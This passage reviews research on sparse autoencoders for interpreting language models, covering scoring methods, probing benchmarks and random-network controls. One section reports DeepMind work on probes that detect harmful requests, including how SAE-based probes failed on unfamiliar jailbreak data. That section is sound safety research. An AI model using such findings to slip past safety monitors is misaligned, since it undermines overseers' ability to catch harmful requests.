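Another group of latents represents different things in different texts, so no fixed description would fit such a latent well. One latent tracked facts about a casino in one passage and healthcare in another. When the researchers steered the model along such latents, a judge could usually match the resulting text to examples from the same passage. When the examples came from other passages, the judge found 53% to 80% of cases unclear.

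A pair of dense latents pointing in opposite directions also reconstructs most of the first principal component, and these latents generally can't be interpreted at first sight. Changing the dictionary size or L0 did not remove them. The study explained fewer than half of the dense latents. The rest may be mixtures of sparse features or have functions that nobody has recognised yet.

### What the score rewards

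Detection suits units that are rarely active, because it requires passages on which the unit is never active. If activity were independent from token to token, 97% of 32-token passages would qualify for a unit active on 0.1% of tokens, but only 3% would qualify for a unit active on 10% of tokens. A principal component is positive on roughly half of all tokens, so almost no passage would qualify unless the analyst set a higher threshold for counting it as active.

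The test is also easier for units that are rarely active. Suppose a latent is active on "bank" only in the financial sense, but is described simply as "the word bank". All the active passages contain the word, and hardly any random passage does, so the incomplete description would score close to 1. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest drawing the inactive passages from similar latents, which would include passages about riverbanks. Their 32-token windows also put latents that depend on long contexts at a disadvantage. Liu and Han found that independent components whose values are distributed less like a bell curve tend to need less context to become active, which makes them easier to explain from their top examples.

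The latents' directions must also contribute to their high scores, because rare activation alone does not produce such scores. Even with Cunningham and colleagues' thresholds, principal and independent components scored well below the latents, and restricting neurons to the 32 most active per token improved their scores only slightly.

The usual scores also don't measure how a unit affects the model's output. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words connected with reputation, but it scores only 0.6 on detection because the contexts that activate it have no simple description. Paulo and colleagues introduced intervention scoring for such cases. They amplify a latent while the model writes and measure how much the resulting text helps another model guess the latent's description. On average, latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test. This may help explain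 why the SAEs' advantage faded in the late layers in the 2023 results, since Cunningham and colleagues suspected that many latents there are best described by their effect on the next token.

An average over latents counts each one equally, however often it is active. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues' figures imply about 105 dense latents in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, each active on more than a tenth of tokens. On average, more than ten of them are therefore active on each token, yet they barely affect an average over thousands of latents. Equal weights are reasonable for someone who wants to browse a dictionary, but less so for someone who wants to know how much of an activation is readable. Weighting latents by how often they are active would address this, but the result would depend heavily on the dense latents, which the test handles worst.

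### Readability and usefulness

A latent that is easy to interpret should also be useful for changing what a model does. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, using 90 SAEs of five types trained on three models. They added a latent's direction to the model's activations while the model answered a request. A judge then rated whether the answer was fluent, followed the request and included the concept in the latent's description.

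SAEs with higher interpretability scores steered the model somewhat better, with a rank correlation of about 0.30. In about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the one with the higher score also steered better, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and there was no clear correlation at an L0 of 520 or more. Wang and colleagues then kept only the latents that most changed the model's confidence about the next token. Steering improved considerably, but its correlation with the interpretability score fell to about zero.

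## Do sparse autoencoders pick out known concepts better than probes do?

SAEs usually pick out a known concept better than neurons or principal components do, but worse than a probe does. Neurons, principal components and SAE latents are all obtained without labelled examples, so comparing them shows which method happens to give a concept its own direction. A probe has an easier task because it learns its direction from labelled examples. An SAE can therefore do worse than a probe and still find structure that PCA misses.

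### Sparse probing

To test an SAE on a known concept, an analyst first has to work out which latents belong to it. In sparse probing, the analyst takes texts with and without the concept, such as biographies of nurses and of other people, and computes for each latent $j$ the gap between its average values on the two groups:

$$g_j = \left|\,\overline{h_j}^{\,+} - \overline{h_j}^{\,-}\right|.$$

The analyst keeps the $k$ latents with the largest gaps and trains a logistic regression on those alone. If one latent tracks the concept closely, $k = 1$ gives high accuracy. If the SAE has spread the concept over dozens of latents, accuracy will be low even though the activation contains the information.

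Karvonen and colleagues included 35 such yes-or-no tasks in SAEBench. The texts are biographies, Amazon reviews, European Parliament proceedings, computer code and news articles, and the concepts include professions, sentiment, languages and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. All the SAEs clearly beat a classifier that uses $k$ coordinates of the residual stream. That classifier scored 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

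Single coordinates are a weak baseline, since Cunningham and colleagues found them no easier to interpret than random directions. Having about 28 times as many candidates explains little of the largest SAEs' lead over the 2,304 coordinates by itself. If all the directions were random, the best of 65,000 would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with the concept's direction, compared with 0.08 for the best of 2,304. Most of the lead must come from the latents' directions or thresholds. Researchers can check how much of this depends on training by using SAEs with some parts frozen at random values.

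PCA is a stronger baseline. Karvonen and colleagues fitted it to 200 million activations and treated every component as a latent. If the columns of $V$ are the components, the encoder and decoder are

$$h = V^\top (x - \bar{x}), \qquad \hat{x} = V h + \bar{x} = x.$$

The reconstruction is perfect because $V$ only rotates the activation and the decoder rotates it back. But this baseline has an L0 of about 2,304, compared with 20 to 200 for a typical SAE, so its perfect reconstruction isn't evidence that PCA compresses well. Sparse probing is a fairer test because the classifier uses only $k$ numbers from either method.

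The SAEs' lead over PCA grew substantially as $k$ rose from 1 to 5. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that SAEs may be especially good at capturing concepts that need several latents. The choice of tasks may also matter. The difference between French and German text, or between Python and C, probably accounts for a lot of variance, so a single principal component could separate the two languages fairly well. A narrower concept would be harder for PCA to separate.

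None of these scores is close to that of a probe that reads the entire residual stream, which was 94% accurate on Pythia-1B. The SAEs' scores fell within a narrow range, so sparse probing is better at distinguishing SAEs from single coordinates than at ranking SAEs against each other.

### Changing one concept and leaving the rest alone

A latent can predict a concept well but also carry information about related ones. RAVEL, a test that Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks for this by editing the model's activations. In SAEBench's version, the analyst runs the activations for the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" through the SAE, copies the values of some latents from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and puts it back into the model. If the SAE separates a city's country from its language, copying the right latents will change the model's output for Paris's country to Japan but leave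 its output for the language as French.

The score is the average of a cause score, which measures how often the chosen attribute changes as intended, and an isolation score, which measures how often the other attributes stay the same. A method that copies nothing gets perfect isolation but has no effect, and one that copies everything changes the country but also the language. Both average about 0.5, so a score is informative only if it is well above that.

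SAEs get some help from labels here, because Karvonen and colleagues used 7,000 labelled examples to train a mask that determines which latents to copy. Only the SAE directions came from unlabelled data. For comparison, they also trained distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns its own directions from the labels. It rotates the activation space until swapping a few of the rotated coordinates has the intended effect. DAS with a mask scored 0.87, which Karvonen and colleagues treat as the upper limit for an SAE.

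Two further SAEBench tests delete latents instead of swapping them. In spurious correlation removal, the analyst trains a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so that it learns gender along with profession. The analyst then sets the latents most relevant to gender to zero and tests the classifier on a balanced set of people. The score is

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{deleted}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}},$$

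where $A_{\text{biased}}$ and $A_{\text{deleted}}$ are the accuracies before and after the deletion and $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is that of a probe trained on profession alone. If deletion raises accuracy from 60% to 75% and the ideal probe reaches 95%, the score is 0.43. The other test, targeted probe perturbation, deletes the latents for one class and checks whether probes for other classes suffer. Liu and Han used a test of this kind for their comparison with ICA.

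Deleting a concept is a stricter test than steering with it, because the concept disappears only if the analyst has found all the latents that carry it. Most types of SAE got worse at removing spurious correlations as their dictionaries grew, even when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of deleted latents. They suspect that larger dictionaries split a concept across more latents. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow concepts together in a hierarchy. It reconstructed activations slightly worse than the best designs but separated concepts much better.

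Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) used a different benchmark, *MIB*, to compare methods for locating a causal variable, a quantity that the model computes on the way to its answer. They changed the variable's value inside the model and checked whether the output changed accordingly. DAS did best, and SAE latents did no better than the raw coordinates of the activation.

This is compatible with the SAEs' clear win in sparse probing, where the classifier is limited to a few units. A method that can select many coordinates doesn't need any single one to match the concept. SAEs may therefore describe concepts more compactly without making them easier to manipulate.

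Supervised methods have also improved since. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports the results of an open competition on the same benchmark. Entries that used nonlinear functions or small neural networks during training located causal variables substantially better, so the linear version of DAS is no longer the strongest supervised method to compare SAEs against.

### Adding an SAE to an ordinary set of methods

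In theory, an SAE cannot add information about a concept, because its latents are a function of the activation. With unlimited labelled data, a flexible enough classifier on the raw activation must do at least as well as one on the latents. But labelled data are usually limited. A linear probe on Gemma-2-9B fits 3,584 weights, while a probe on 16 latents fits only 16, plus an offset in each case. If the latents match real concepts, the smaller probe should be less likely to fit chance patterns in the training set.

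Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with ordinary probes on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player, or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They trained the SAE probes on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two labels, using public SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. For the ordinary probes, they applied five methods to the last token's raw activation: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

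They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They then asked how much a researcher would gain from having SAE probes available as well. For a set of methods $P$, let $p^*(P)$ be the method with the best AUC on validation data, which are labelled examples held back from training. The gain is

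$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(P \cup \text{SAE})\big) - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(P)\big).$$

This is close to the definition of marginal structure as a gain over the best existing method, except that the researcher has to choose a method before seeing the test scores. Choosing afterwards would inflate the result. If two methods are equally good and chance shifts each test score by about 0.02, the higher score will be about 0.011 too high on average. Kantamneni and Engels, writing on the Alignment Forum as Subhash and Josh, recall that SAEs at first seemed to do better on some very noisy datasets, but that the advantage disappeared when they chose methods by validation score.

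With plenty of balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. This is not surprising, since an SAE discards some information and there was enough data to train a full probe. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore tried four harder conditions:

| Condition | What they varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
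| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | SAE probe no better than logistic regression |
| Changed test data | New languages, altered names and harder examples, on 8 datasets | SAE probes often worse than logistic regression |

The first three results also held on Llama-3.1-8B. Validation data are misleading when the labels are wrong or the test data change, so in those two conditions Kantamneni and colleagues compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

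Including several SAE probes among the candidates might have put SAEs at a disadvantage, because each extra candidate raises the chance of picking a method that did well on the validation data only by luck. But the best SAE probe also did worse than the best ordinary method when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two directly. The type of SAE made little difference. Among eight designs from 2023 and 2024, the newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

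A latent can be narrower than its description. For example, one latent described as detecting mentions of living rooms identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. It seems to represent an English expression rather than a type of room.

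### Using every token

SAE probes looked better when they used latent values from the whole text. In 2024, a team at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting a biology-related risk if each latent was represented by its highest value anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the share on which SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

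But the competing probes still read only the last token. Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate works poorly, because the coordinates have no special meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained a probe that learns which tokens to read:

$$\sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{\exp(x_t \cdot q)}{\sum_s \exp(x_s \cdot q)}.$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ detects the concept. When this probe was added to the comparison, the SAEs' win rate fell to 8.7%. More than half of their apparent wins had come from giving only the SAE access to the whole text. SAE probes may still be useful occasionally, but a researcher would need to know in advance when to choose one.

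### Detecting harmful requests

An ordinary probe should be most likely to fail when the test data differ from the training data, because it can pick up any pattern that happens to separate the training examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 on requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The probe had to detect harmful intent in the user's request, whether or not the model would have refused it.

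They made the task harder by adding jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and by wrapping harmful text in innocent instructions, such as a request to count its words. The 3,850 test examples in the unfamiliar set came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent instructions that were absent from training.

A linear probe on the residual stream had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and more than 0.999 on unfamiliar data. The best single latents did much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but clearly worse on unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful latents would leave less room for misleading patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

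Part of the problem was that the SAE discarded information. When a linear probe was trained on the SAE's full reconstruction, its AUC was only 0.002 lower on familiar test data but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, so the missing information mattered mainly for new kinds of request. An SAE can explain most of the variance and still lose information that a particular task needs.

It is harder to say why the small sets of latents failed. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model represents, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. Or the model may represent the right concepts, but the SAE may not have learned them cleanly. Smith and colleagues think several such causes probably contributed. The linear probe's success shows that a useful direction exists, but that direction could be a mixture of many features rather than a single feature that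 the SAE missed.

The SAE did help prepare the data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, which probably made the linear probe more reliable on new data. The team still lowered the priority of basic SAE research, citing this study and negative results from other groups.

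### Detection and steering on 500 concepts

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared PCA, SAEs and supervised methods. They took 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept already had a latent that was supposed to match it. For each concept, a language model wrote examples, including 144 for training. The detection tests included texts that used related words in a different sense. In the steering tests, they used each method to try to make the model include the concept in its answers, and a judge rated whether the answers contained the concept, followed the instruction and were fluent.

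Difference of means, one of the simplest methods, uses the step from the negative examples' average activation to the positive examples' average as its direction. The table gives averages over two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Use of labelled examples | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
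| ReFT-r1, trained to detect and steer together | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent with the best detection score | To choose the latent | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | Yes | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| SAE latent with the matching description | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| First principal component | Positive examples only | 0.652 | 0.105 |

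SAEs did better than the first principal component but worse than difference of means at both detection and steering. The linear probe was excellent at detection but steered worse than the SAE, which is possible because a probe's direction can differ from the shift that the concept causes.

The SAE's low detection score is mostly due to the descriptions of its latents. When Wu and colleagues used the training labels to choose a latent, the SAE's AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, which closed about 90% of the gap to difference of means. The dictionary usually contained a latent that detected the concept well, but the description naming the concept often belonged to a different latent. Better descriptions would help people find the right latent, but even 0.917 isn't very impressive, because counting words did almost as well. Many of these concepts were therefore easy to detect without a language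 model's activations.

PCA's disadvantage was clearer when the concept was rare, as most concepts are in ordinary text. Wu and colleagues repeated the detection test with only about 1% positive examples and measured F1, which is high only if a method finds most of the positives and raises few false alarms. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, SAEs and PCA both scored about 0.77 with balanced data. With rare concepts, SAEs scored 0.28 and PCA 0.16, while difference of means fell from 0.92 to 0.71. Sparse latents seem to reduce false alarms, but far less than labels do.

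Choosing latents by their detection scores slightly reduced the steering score, from 0.165 to 0.157. Later work by Wang and colleagues suggests that choosing latents by their effect on the model's output would improve steering considerably, so these results could underestimate how well the same SAEs can steer. But prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAEs and requires only a description of the concept.

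### Concepts that nobody has labelled

Peng and colleagues argue that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task, because probing and steering begin with a concept that somebody has already chosen. In many investigations, the researcher is trying to find out which concept matters. Even if it is a familiar one, such as surprise, a researcher who doesn't know to look for it has no labels to train a probe, whereas an SAE provides thousands of candidates to search.

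Their main evidence comes from a 2025 study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on news headlines and what distinguishes Republican from Democratic speeches in Congress. Movva is also a lead author of the position paper. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on vectors that summarise whole texts, selected the latents that best predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. This method produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than selecting coordinates of the original vectors, prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting short phrases. People also rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

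Peng and colleagues also cite research on how language models produce their answers. In one experiment, Anthropic researchers gave a model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Units for "rabbit" and for words that rhyme with "it" were active before the model wrote the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Changing these units supported this explanation. The units came from close relatives of SAEs. The experiment shows that researchers can use such units to find a plan nobody had thought to probe for, but it doesn't show that they would have missed the plan if they had studied neurons instead. Arora and colleagues also found meaningful units among the neurons involved in a question about state capitals.

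An unreliable latent does less harm in this kind of work than in detection, where every example it misses is an error. Suppose a researcher uses a latent to form the hypothesis that headlines about protests attract more readers, but the latent is inactive on half of those headlines. The researcher can have people or a language model label all the headlines for protests and test the hypothesis on those labels, so the latent's gaps do not affect the final test. This kind of check fits recent calls for interpretability claims that other researchers can reproduce and could prove false, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

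The argument explains why an SAE might be useful even though probes outperform it, but SAEs are not the only way to discover concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responded to ungrammatical sentences and often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset. Many of the labels were wrong, and the majority answer from three language models differed from 25% of them. In another dataset, a punctuation latent led the researchers to notice that AI-written texts tended to end with a full stop and human texts with a space.

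Ordinary logistic regression also exposed both problems. In the grammar dataset, Kantamneni and colleagues examined sentences labeled grammatical that the classifier confidently classified as ungrammatical. In the other dataset, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. Subhash and Josh still found the SAE considerably easier to use, partly because Neuronpedia already had descriptions of its latents. They also doubt that logistic regression would reveal a misleading pattern that was only the second or third most important, since a classifier combines everything it has learned into one direction.

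In a more recent example from physics, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a model that estimates the direction of neutrinos from flashes of light in Antarctic ice (*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*). They tested candidate latents on new data and across separately trained SAEs, and found some that tracked the brightness of an event and the quality of the detector's signal. Removing these latents hardly changed the predicted direction, so the model had learned this information but barely used it for the task.

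This gave Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues the idea of training a second output to predict the error in the direction estimate. The median error was 3.2 degrees for the 20% of events that this output rated best, compared with 20.2 degrees when they selected events by the best single detector measurement. The new output relied on the brightness and quality latents, but it read the model's original activations and could have been trained without an SAE. The SAE helped the researchers decide what to look for, and the difference between 20.2 and 3.2 degrees doesn't measure that contribution.

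A fair test of the discovery argument would therefore replace the SAE and leave the rest of the process unchanged. Researchers could obtain candidates from the same text vectors using an SAE, PCA, ICA, k-means and groups of neurons. The same language model would describe the candidates that best predict the outcome, and researchers could test the same number of hypotheses for each method. Peng and colleagues list single coordinates and topic models among their baselines, but not PCA, ICA or k-means on the same vectors. Liu and Han's results make ICA an especially important comparison because, like an SAE, it looks for rare, large values, and it needs far less data to fit.

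The final comparison would have to use new texts with fresh labels for each proposed concept, because a large dictionary offers more chances for a false discovery. If none of 65,000 latents were related to the outcome, more than 3,000 would still pass the usual 5% significance test. Researchers could also hide a known pattern in a dataset, as happened by accident with the full stops, and count how often people using each method find it within a fixed time. They should include patterns that are only the second or third strongest, because an SAE has the best chance of finding something there that an ordinary classifier misses.

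## Does the structure come from the model, the data or the method?

An SAE can have readable latents and good scores even if it reveals little about how the model works. Text has its own regularities, such as recurring words, topics that continue for pages, and differences between code and prose. The model computes its activations from text, so they inherit many of these regularities whether or not later layers use them. SAE training may add others, because it searches for sparse patterns and a large dictionary gives it many chances to find some. A latent for legal language could therefore reflect a concept the model uses, a cluster in the data, or a by-product of SAE training.

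### An imaginary model that draws animals

The interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq illustrated the problem with an imaginary model that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers summarise the request in fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers draw whatever those numbers describe. These later layers contain no concept of a giraffe, and with the right fifty numbers they would draw a unicorn, even if the training data contained no unicorns.

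Bushnaq expected that an SAE trained on the later layers would nevertheless find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and with a larger dictionary perhaps "fat giraffe". This is because SAEs are trained to keep few latents active. Describing a giraffe by its attributes takes about fifty active latents, while a giraffe latent can represent it alone. A TopK SAE that allows 32 active latents could not give each attribute its own latent. The animal latents would be easy to interpret and would reconstruct the activations well, but understanding how the model draws would require the fifty attribute values.

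The example is less worrying for language models, which do many different tasks. The length of an animal's tail is irrelevant in a passage of Latin or a computer program, so attributes that are always active in one task are still rare across all text. An SAE with a limited dictionary is also less likely to give every animal its own latent. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with 50 attributes and 1,000 common combinations. One latent per attribute takes 5,000 latents, and one per combination takes 100,000. An SAE with 16,000 latents has room for all the attributes but not all the combinations. With a million latents it has room for both, so the argument from dictionary size gets weaker as dictionaries grow.

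A real model might also use both descriptions. One part could respond to an animal's size and another to whether the animal is a cat. A dictionary of attributes would make the first part look simple and the second complicated, and a dictionary of animals would do the reverse, so no single dictionary would suit the whole model.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

In 2025, Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* turned this worry into a general argument against trying to understand a network by explaining each layer's inputs and outputs in isolation, as most work with SAEs does. The paper distinguishes features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. It argues that such methods will probably find features of the activations.

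A very small network shows why activations alone cannot settle the matter. Suppose a layer receives a number $x$ and outputs

$$h = \big(\max(x, 0),\ \max(-x, 0)\big).$$

If a network's first layer turns a number $x$ into $h_1 = \max(x, 0)$ and $h_2 = \max(-x, 0)$, every activation lies on one of two axes. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct these activations perfectly, using one latent for positive numbers and the other for negative numbers. If the next layer computes $h_1 + h_2$, it gets $|x|$, so the sign of $x$ has no effect on the output. A second network could have the same first layer but compute $h_1 - h_2$, which is $x$ itself. The two networks have identical activations on the same data, so SAE training would give identical results for both, and no quantity of activations would reveal whether the sign affects a network's output.

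This is a limit on what researchers can prove from activations alone, and they can get around it by also studying what later layers do. It doesn't show that the latents of real SAEs usually miss what the model uses. In his 2024 comments on Neuronpedia, Bloom gave a reason to expect some agreement. A language model is trained to predict text, and learning the text's structure helps it do that. For example, legal language is a regularity in the data, and recognising it can improve the model's predictions. Bloom thought this made the original worry hard to test, because it was unclear what a researcher would observe if an SAE had captured structure in the data that the model did not use.

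Changing a single latent can have a large effect on a model's output, although it may also have none. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, looked for the latents that determine whether a model continues with a singular or plural verb. They took pairs of sentence openings such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park", copied the value of one latent from one opening to the other, and measured how far the model's preference for singular verbs moved. For Llama-3.1-8B, they used an SAE trained on the token embedding table. In one type of sentence, giving a single latent its singular value moved the preference 88% of the way from plural to singular, and the opposite change moved it 96% of the way from singular to plural, so the model clearly uses something that this latent captures.

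Other latents did not pass. Pythia-70M had more latents that tracked plural nouns than latents that affected the verb, so some of them apparently described the text without contributing to this behaviour. Another latent strongly promoted plural verbs when Solinsky and Pakhomov raised its activation, but in ordinary sentences it tracked the wrong noun. In "The man that the dogs see", for example, it tracked "dogs", although the next verb has to agree with "man". A latent can therefore affect the output when a researcher changes it, yet play no part in how the model normally does the task.

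Interventions need a control as well. Solinsky and Pakhomov studied an attention head that carried much of the information about plurals from the subject to the end of the sentence. They trained an SAE on the vectors that determine where the head attends, then removed the SAE's latents one at a time. About 11.0% of these removals weakened the transfer by more than half, compared with 11.6% of removals of random directions. Although SAEs for vectors of this kind had explained an exceptionally high share of the variance, the researchers found them useless for this purpose.

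### SAEs trained on random networks

An intervention tests one behaviour at a time. For a broader check, researchers use a network with random weights as the null model. They train an SAE on the network's activations for real text and score the SAE in the usual way. Any structure it finds must come from the text, the network's design or the SAE itself. Bloom suggested looking for complicated latents that do not appear in such networks, even when the networks keep a trained model's token embeddings.

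In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tested a one-layer transformer with random weights and found mostly single-token latents, which respond to one token wherever it occurs. A random network can easily produce these because it still gives every token a fixed starting vector. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) notes that interpretability scores in the 2023 study did separate the random network from the trained one, but its own results on larger models showed a much less clear separation.

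Heap and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with an L0 of 32 on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised except for embeddings | Learned | Random, at the trained model's scale |
| Fully randomised | Random, at the trained model's scale | Random, at the trained model's scale |
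| Before training | Pythia's initial random values | Pythia's initial random values |
| Control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and Heap and colleagues used the fuzzing test to measure how well the descriptions identified active tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in the small models, which fits the 2023 result. Their explained variance was often similar too. The two randomised versions resembled the trained model more than Pythia's own starting point did, perhaps because they kept the scale of the trained weights. The choice of random network can therefore affect the result even when none of the networks has learned anything.

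Much of the score seems to depend on the SAE being able to recognise individual tokens. In the control, which keeps all the learned weights except the embeddings, a token such as "bank" enters the network as a different vector each time, and the descriptions become almost useless. The descriptions work for the fully random networks, which have no learned weights but always give "bank" the same vector.

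Heap and colleagues checked this by measuring how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the activity in a latent's strongest examples that falls on token $t$, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t.$$

A latent that responds only to "bank" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not grow with depth. The random networks thus gave mainly simple latents, as in 2023. The automated score was still high, because "the word bank" is a good description of a single-token latent and a judge can apply it with hardly any errors.

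Entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction, because it was consistently high in the control, where latents responded to unrelated tokens. An abstract latent should respond to many different tokens and also have a description that predicts which ones.

Dictionary size may help explain why the gap in scores narrowed in larger models. Heap and colleagues used 64 latents per dimension, or 32,768 for Pythia-70M and 262,144 for the largest model. Since Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, the largest SAE had enough latents for five per token, while the smallest had too few for even one each. They also suspect that latents in larger SAEs are more specific and therefore easier to describe.

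Keeping the learned embeddings makes the control stricter, because it preserves some of what the model has learned. In an informal test on the feed-forward layers of Pythia-70M, researchers first randomised all the weights. The most interesting latents responded to single tokens such as "man", and most of the others were active on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern. When the researchers restored the original embeddings, some latents responded to small families of tokens such as "make", "makes" and "making". Training had already put related words near each other in the embedding table, so the SAE could find these families even though the later layers were random.

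The network's design can create apparent structure too. Heap and colleagues compared artificial vectors built from sparse features with vectors drawn from a normal distribution. As expected, SAEs described the first kind much more sparsely. But after both kinds passed through a small random network with a ReLU step, the difference nearly disappeared, and SAEs could describe even the transformed noise fairly sparsely. A sparse code for a layer's output is therefore weak evidence that the text or training put sparse features there.

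### Why other comparisons gave different results

Text also seems to be an unusually easy case for a random network. In earlier work on chess, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a concept in language is often tied to a rare word, such as "serendipitous", while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. A chess position also depends on all the earlier moves, so recognising the latest token reveals little about the position.

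On SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs for trained models generally scored higher than SAEs for random ones, except on one metric. This seems compatible with Heap and colleagues' results. Several SAEBench tests involve properties of a whole text, such as the profession in a biography or the sentiment of a review, and single-token latents help less with these. Loss recovered means little for a random network, because the network predicts text badly with or without the SAE.

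In the newest of these comparisons, from 2026, explained variance did not distinguish the trained model from the untrained one. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on the outputs of Pythia-70M's attention and feed-forward blocks, before and after the model was trained. Heap and colleagues had used the residual stream, to which these outputs are added. Solinsky and Pakhomov's SAEs mostly explained 80% to 90% of the variance for the trained model and about the same share for the untrained one.

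Solinsky and Pakhomov argue that this regularity must come from the text, because an SAE could explain only about 6% of the variance of pure Gaussian noise. Their limit is too low, since an SAE could explain roughly that much by keeping an arbitrary 32 of the 512 numbers in each vector. Keeping the 32 largest would explain about 32%, and Jeong and Kim's formula gives an upper limit of 73% for the best possible dictionary of 32,768 latents. The measured scores were higher than 73%, so the untrained network's activations have more structure than noise.

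Word frequencies could account for most of the variance that an SAE explains. In the first feed-forward block of Pythia-70M, the output depends only on the current token. Suppose that the frequency of the $i$-th most common token is proportional to $1/i$, as it roughly is for English words. The 8,192 most common of Pythia's 50,304 tokens then make up about 84% of the text. An SAE with one latent for each of these tokens would explain about 84% of the variance in that block's output, even if the outputs for different tokens were random vectors of equal length.

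Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that training gives the activations a structure better suited to producing language, without making them more regular. Equal explained variance is compatible with this, but we would also see it if the trained network had replaced many simple regularities with more abstract ones that happen to account for a similar share of the variance.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model unchanged and randomised parts of the SAE. They reasoned that if a score depends on learning the right latents, an SAE that cannot learn some of them should score much worse.

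Three designs restrict what a sparse autoencoder can learn. In the frozen decoder, the directions that latents add to the reconstruction are random and never change, but the encoder still learns when to use them. In the frozen encoder, each latent responds to a fixed random direction, and only its threshold and the decoder can learn. The soft-frozen decoder also starts with random directions but lets them move, provided that each keeps a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. If a training step moves a direction past this limit, the procedure moves it back to the limit.

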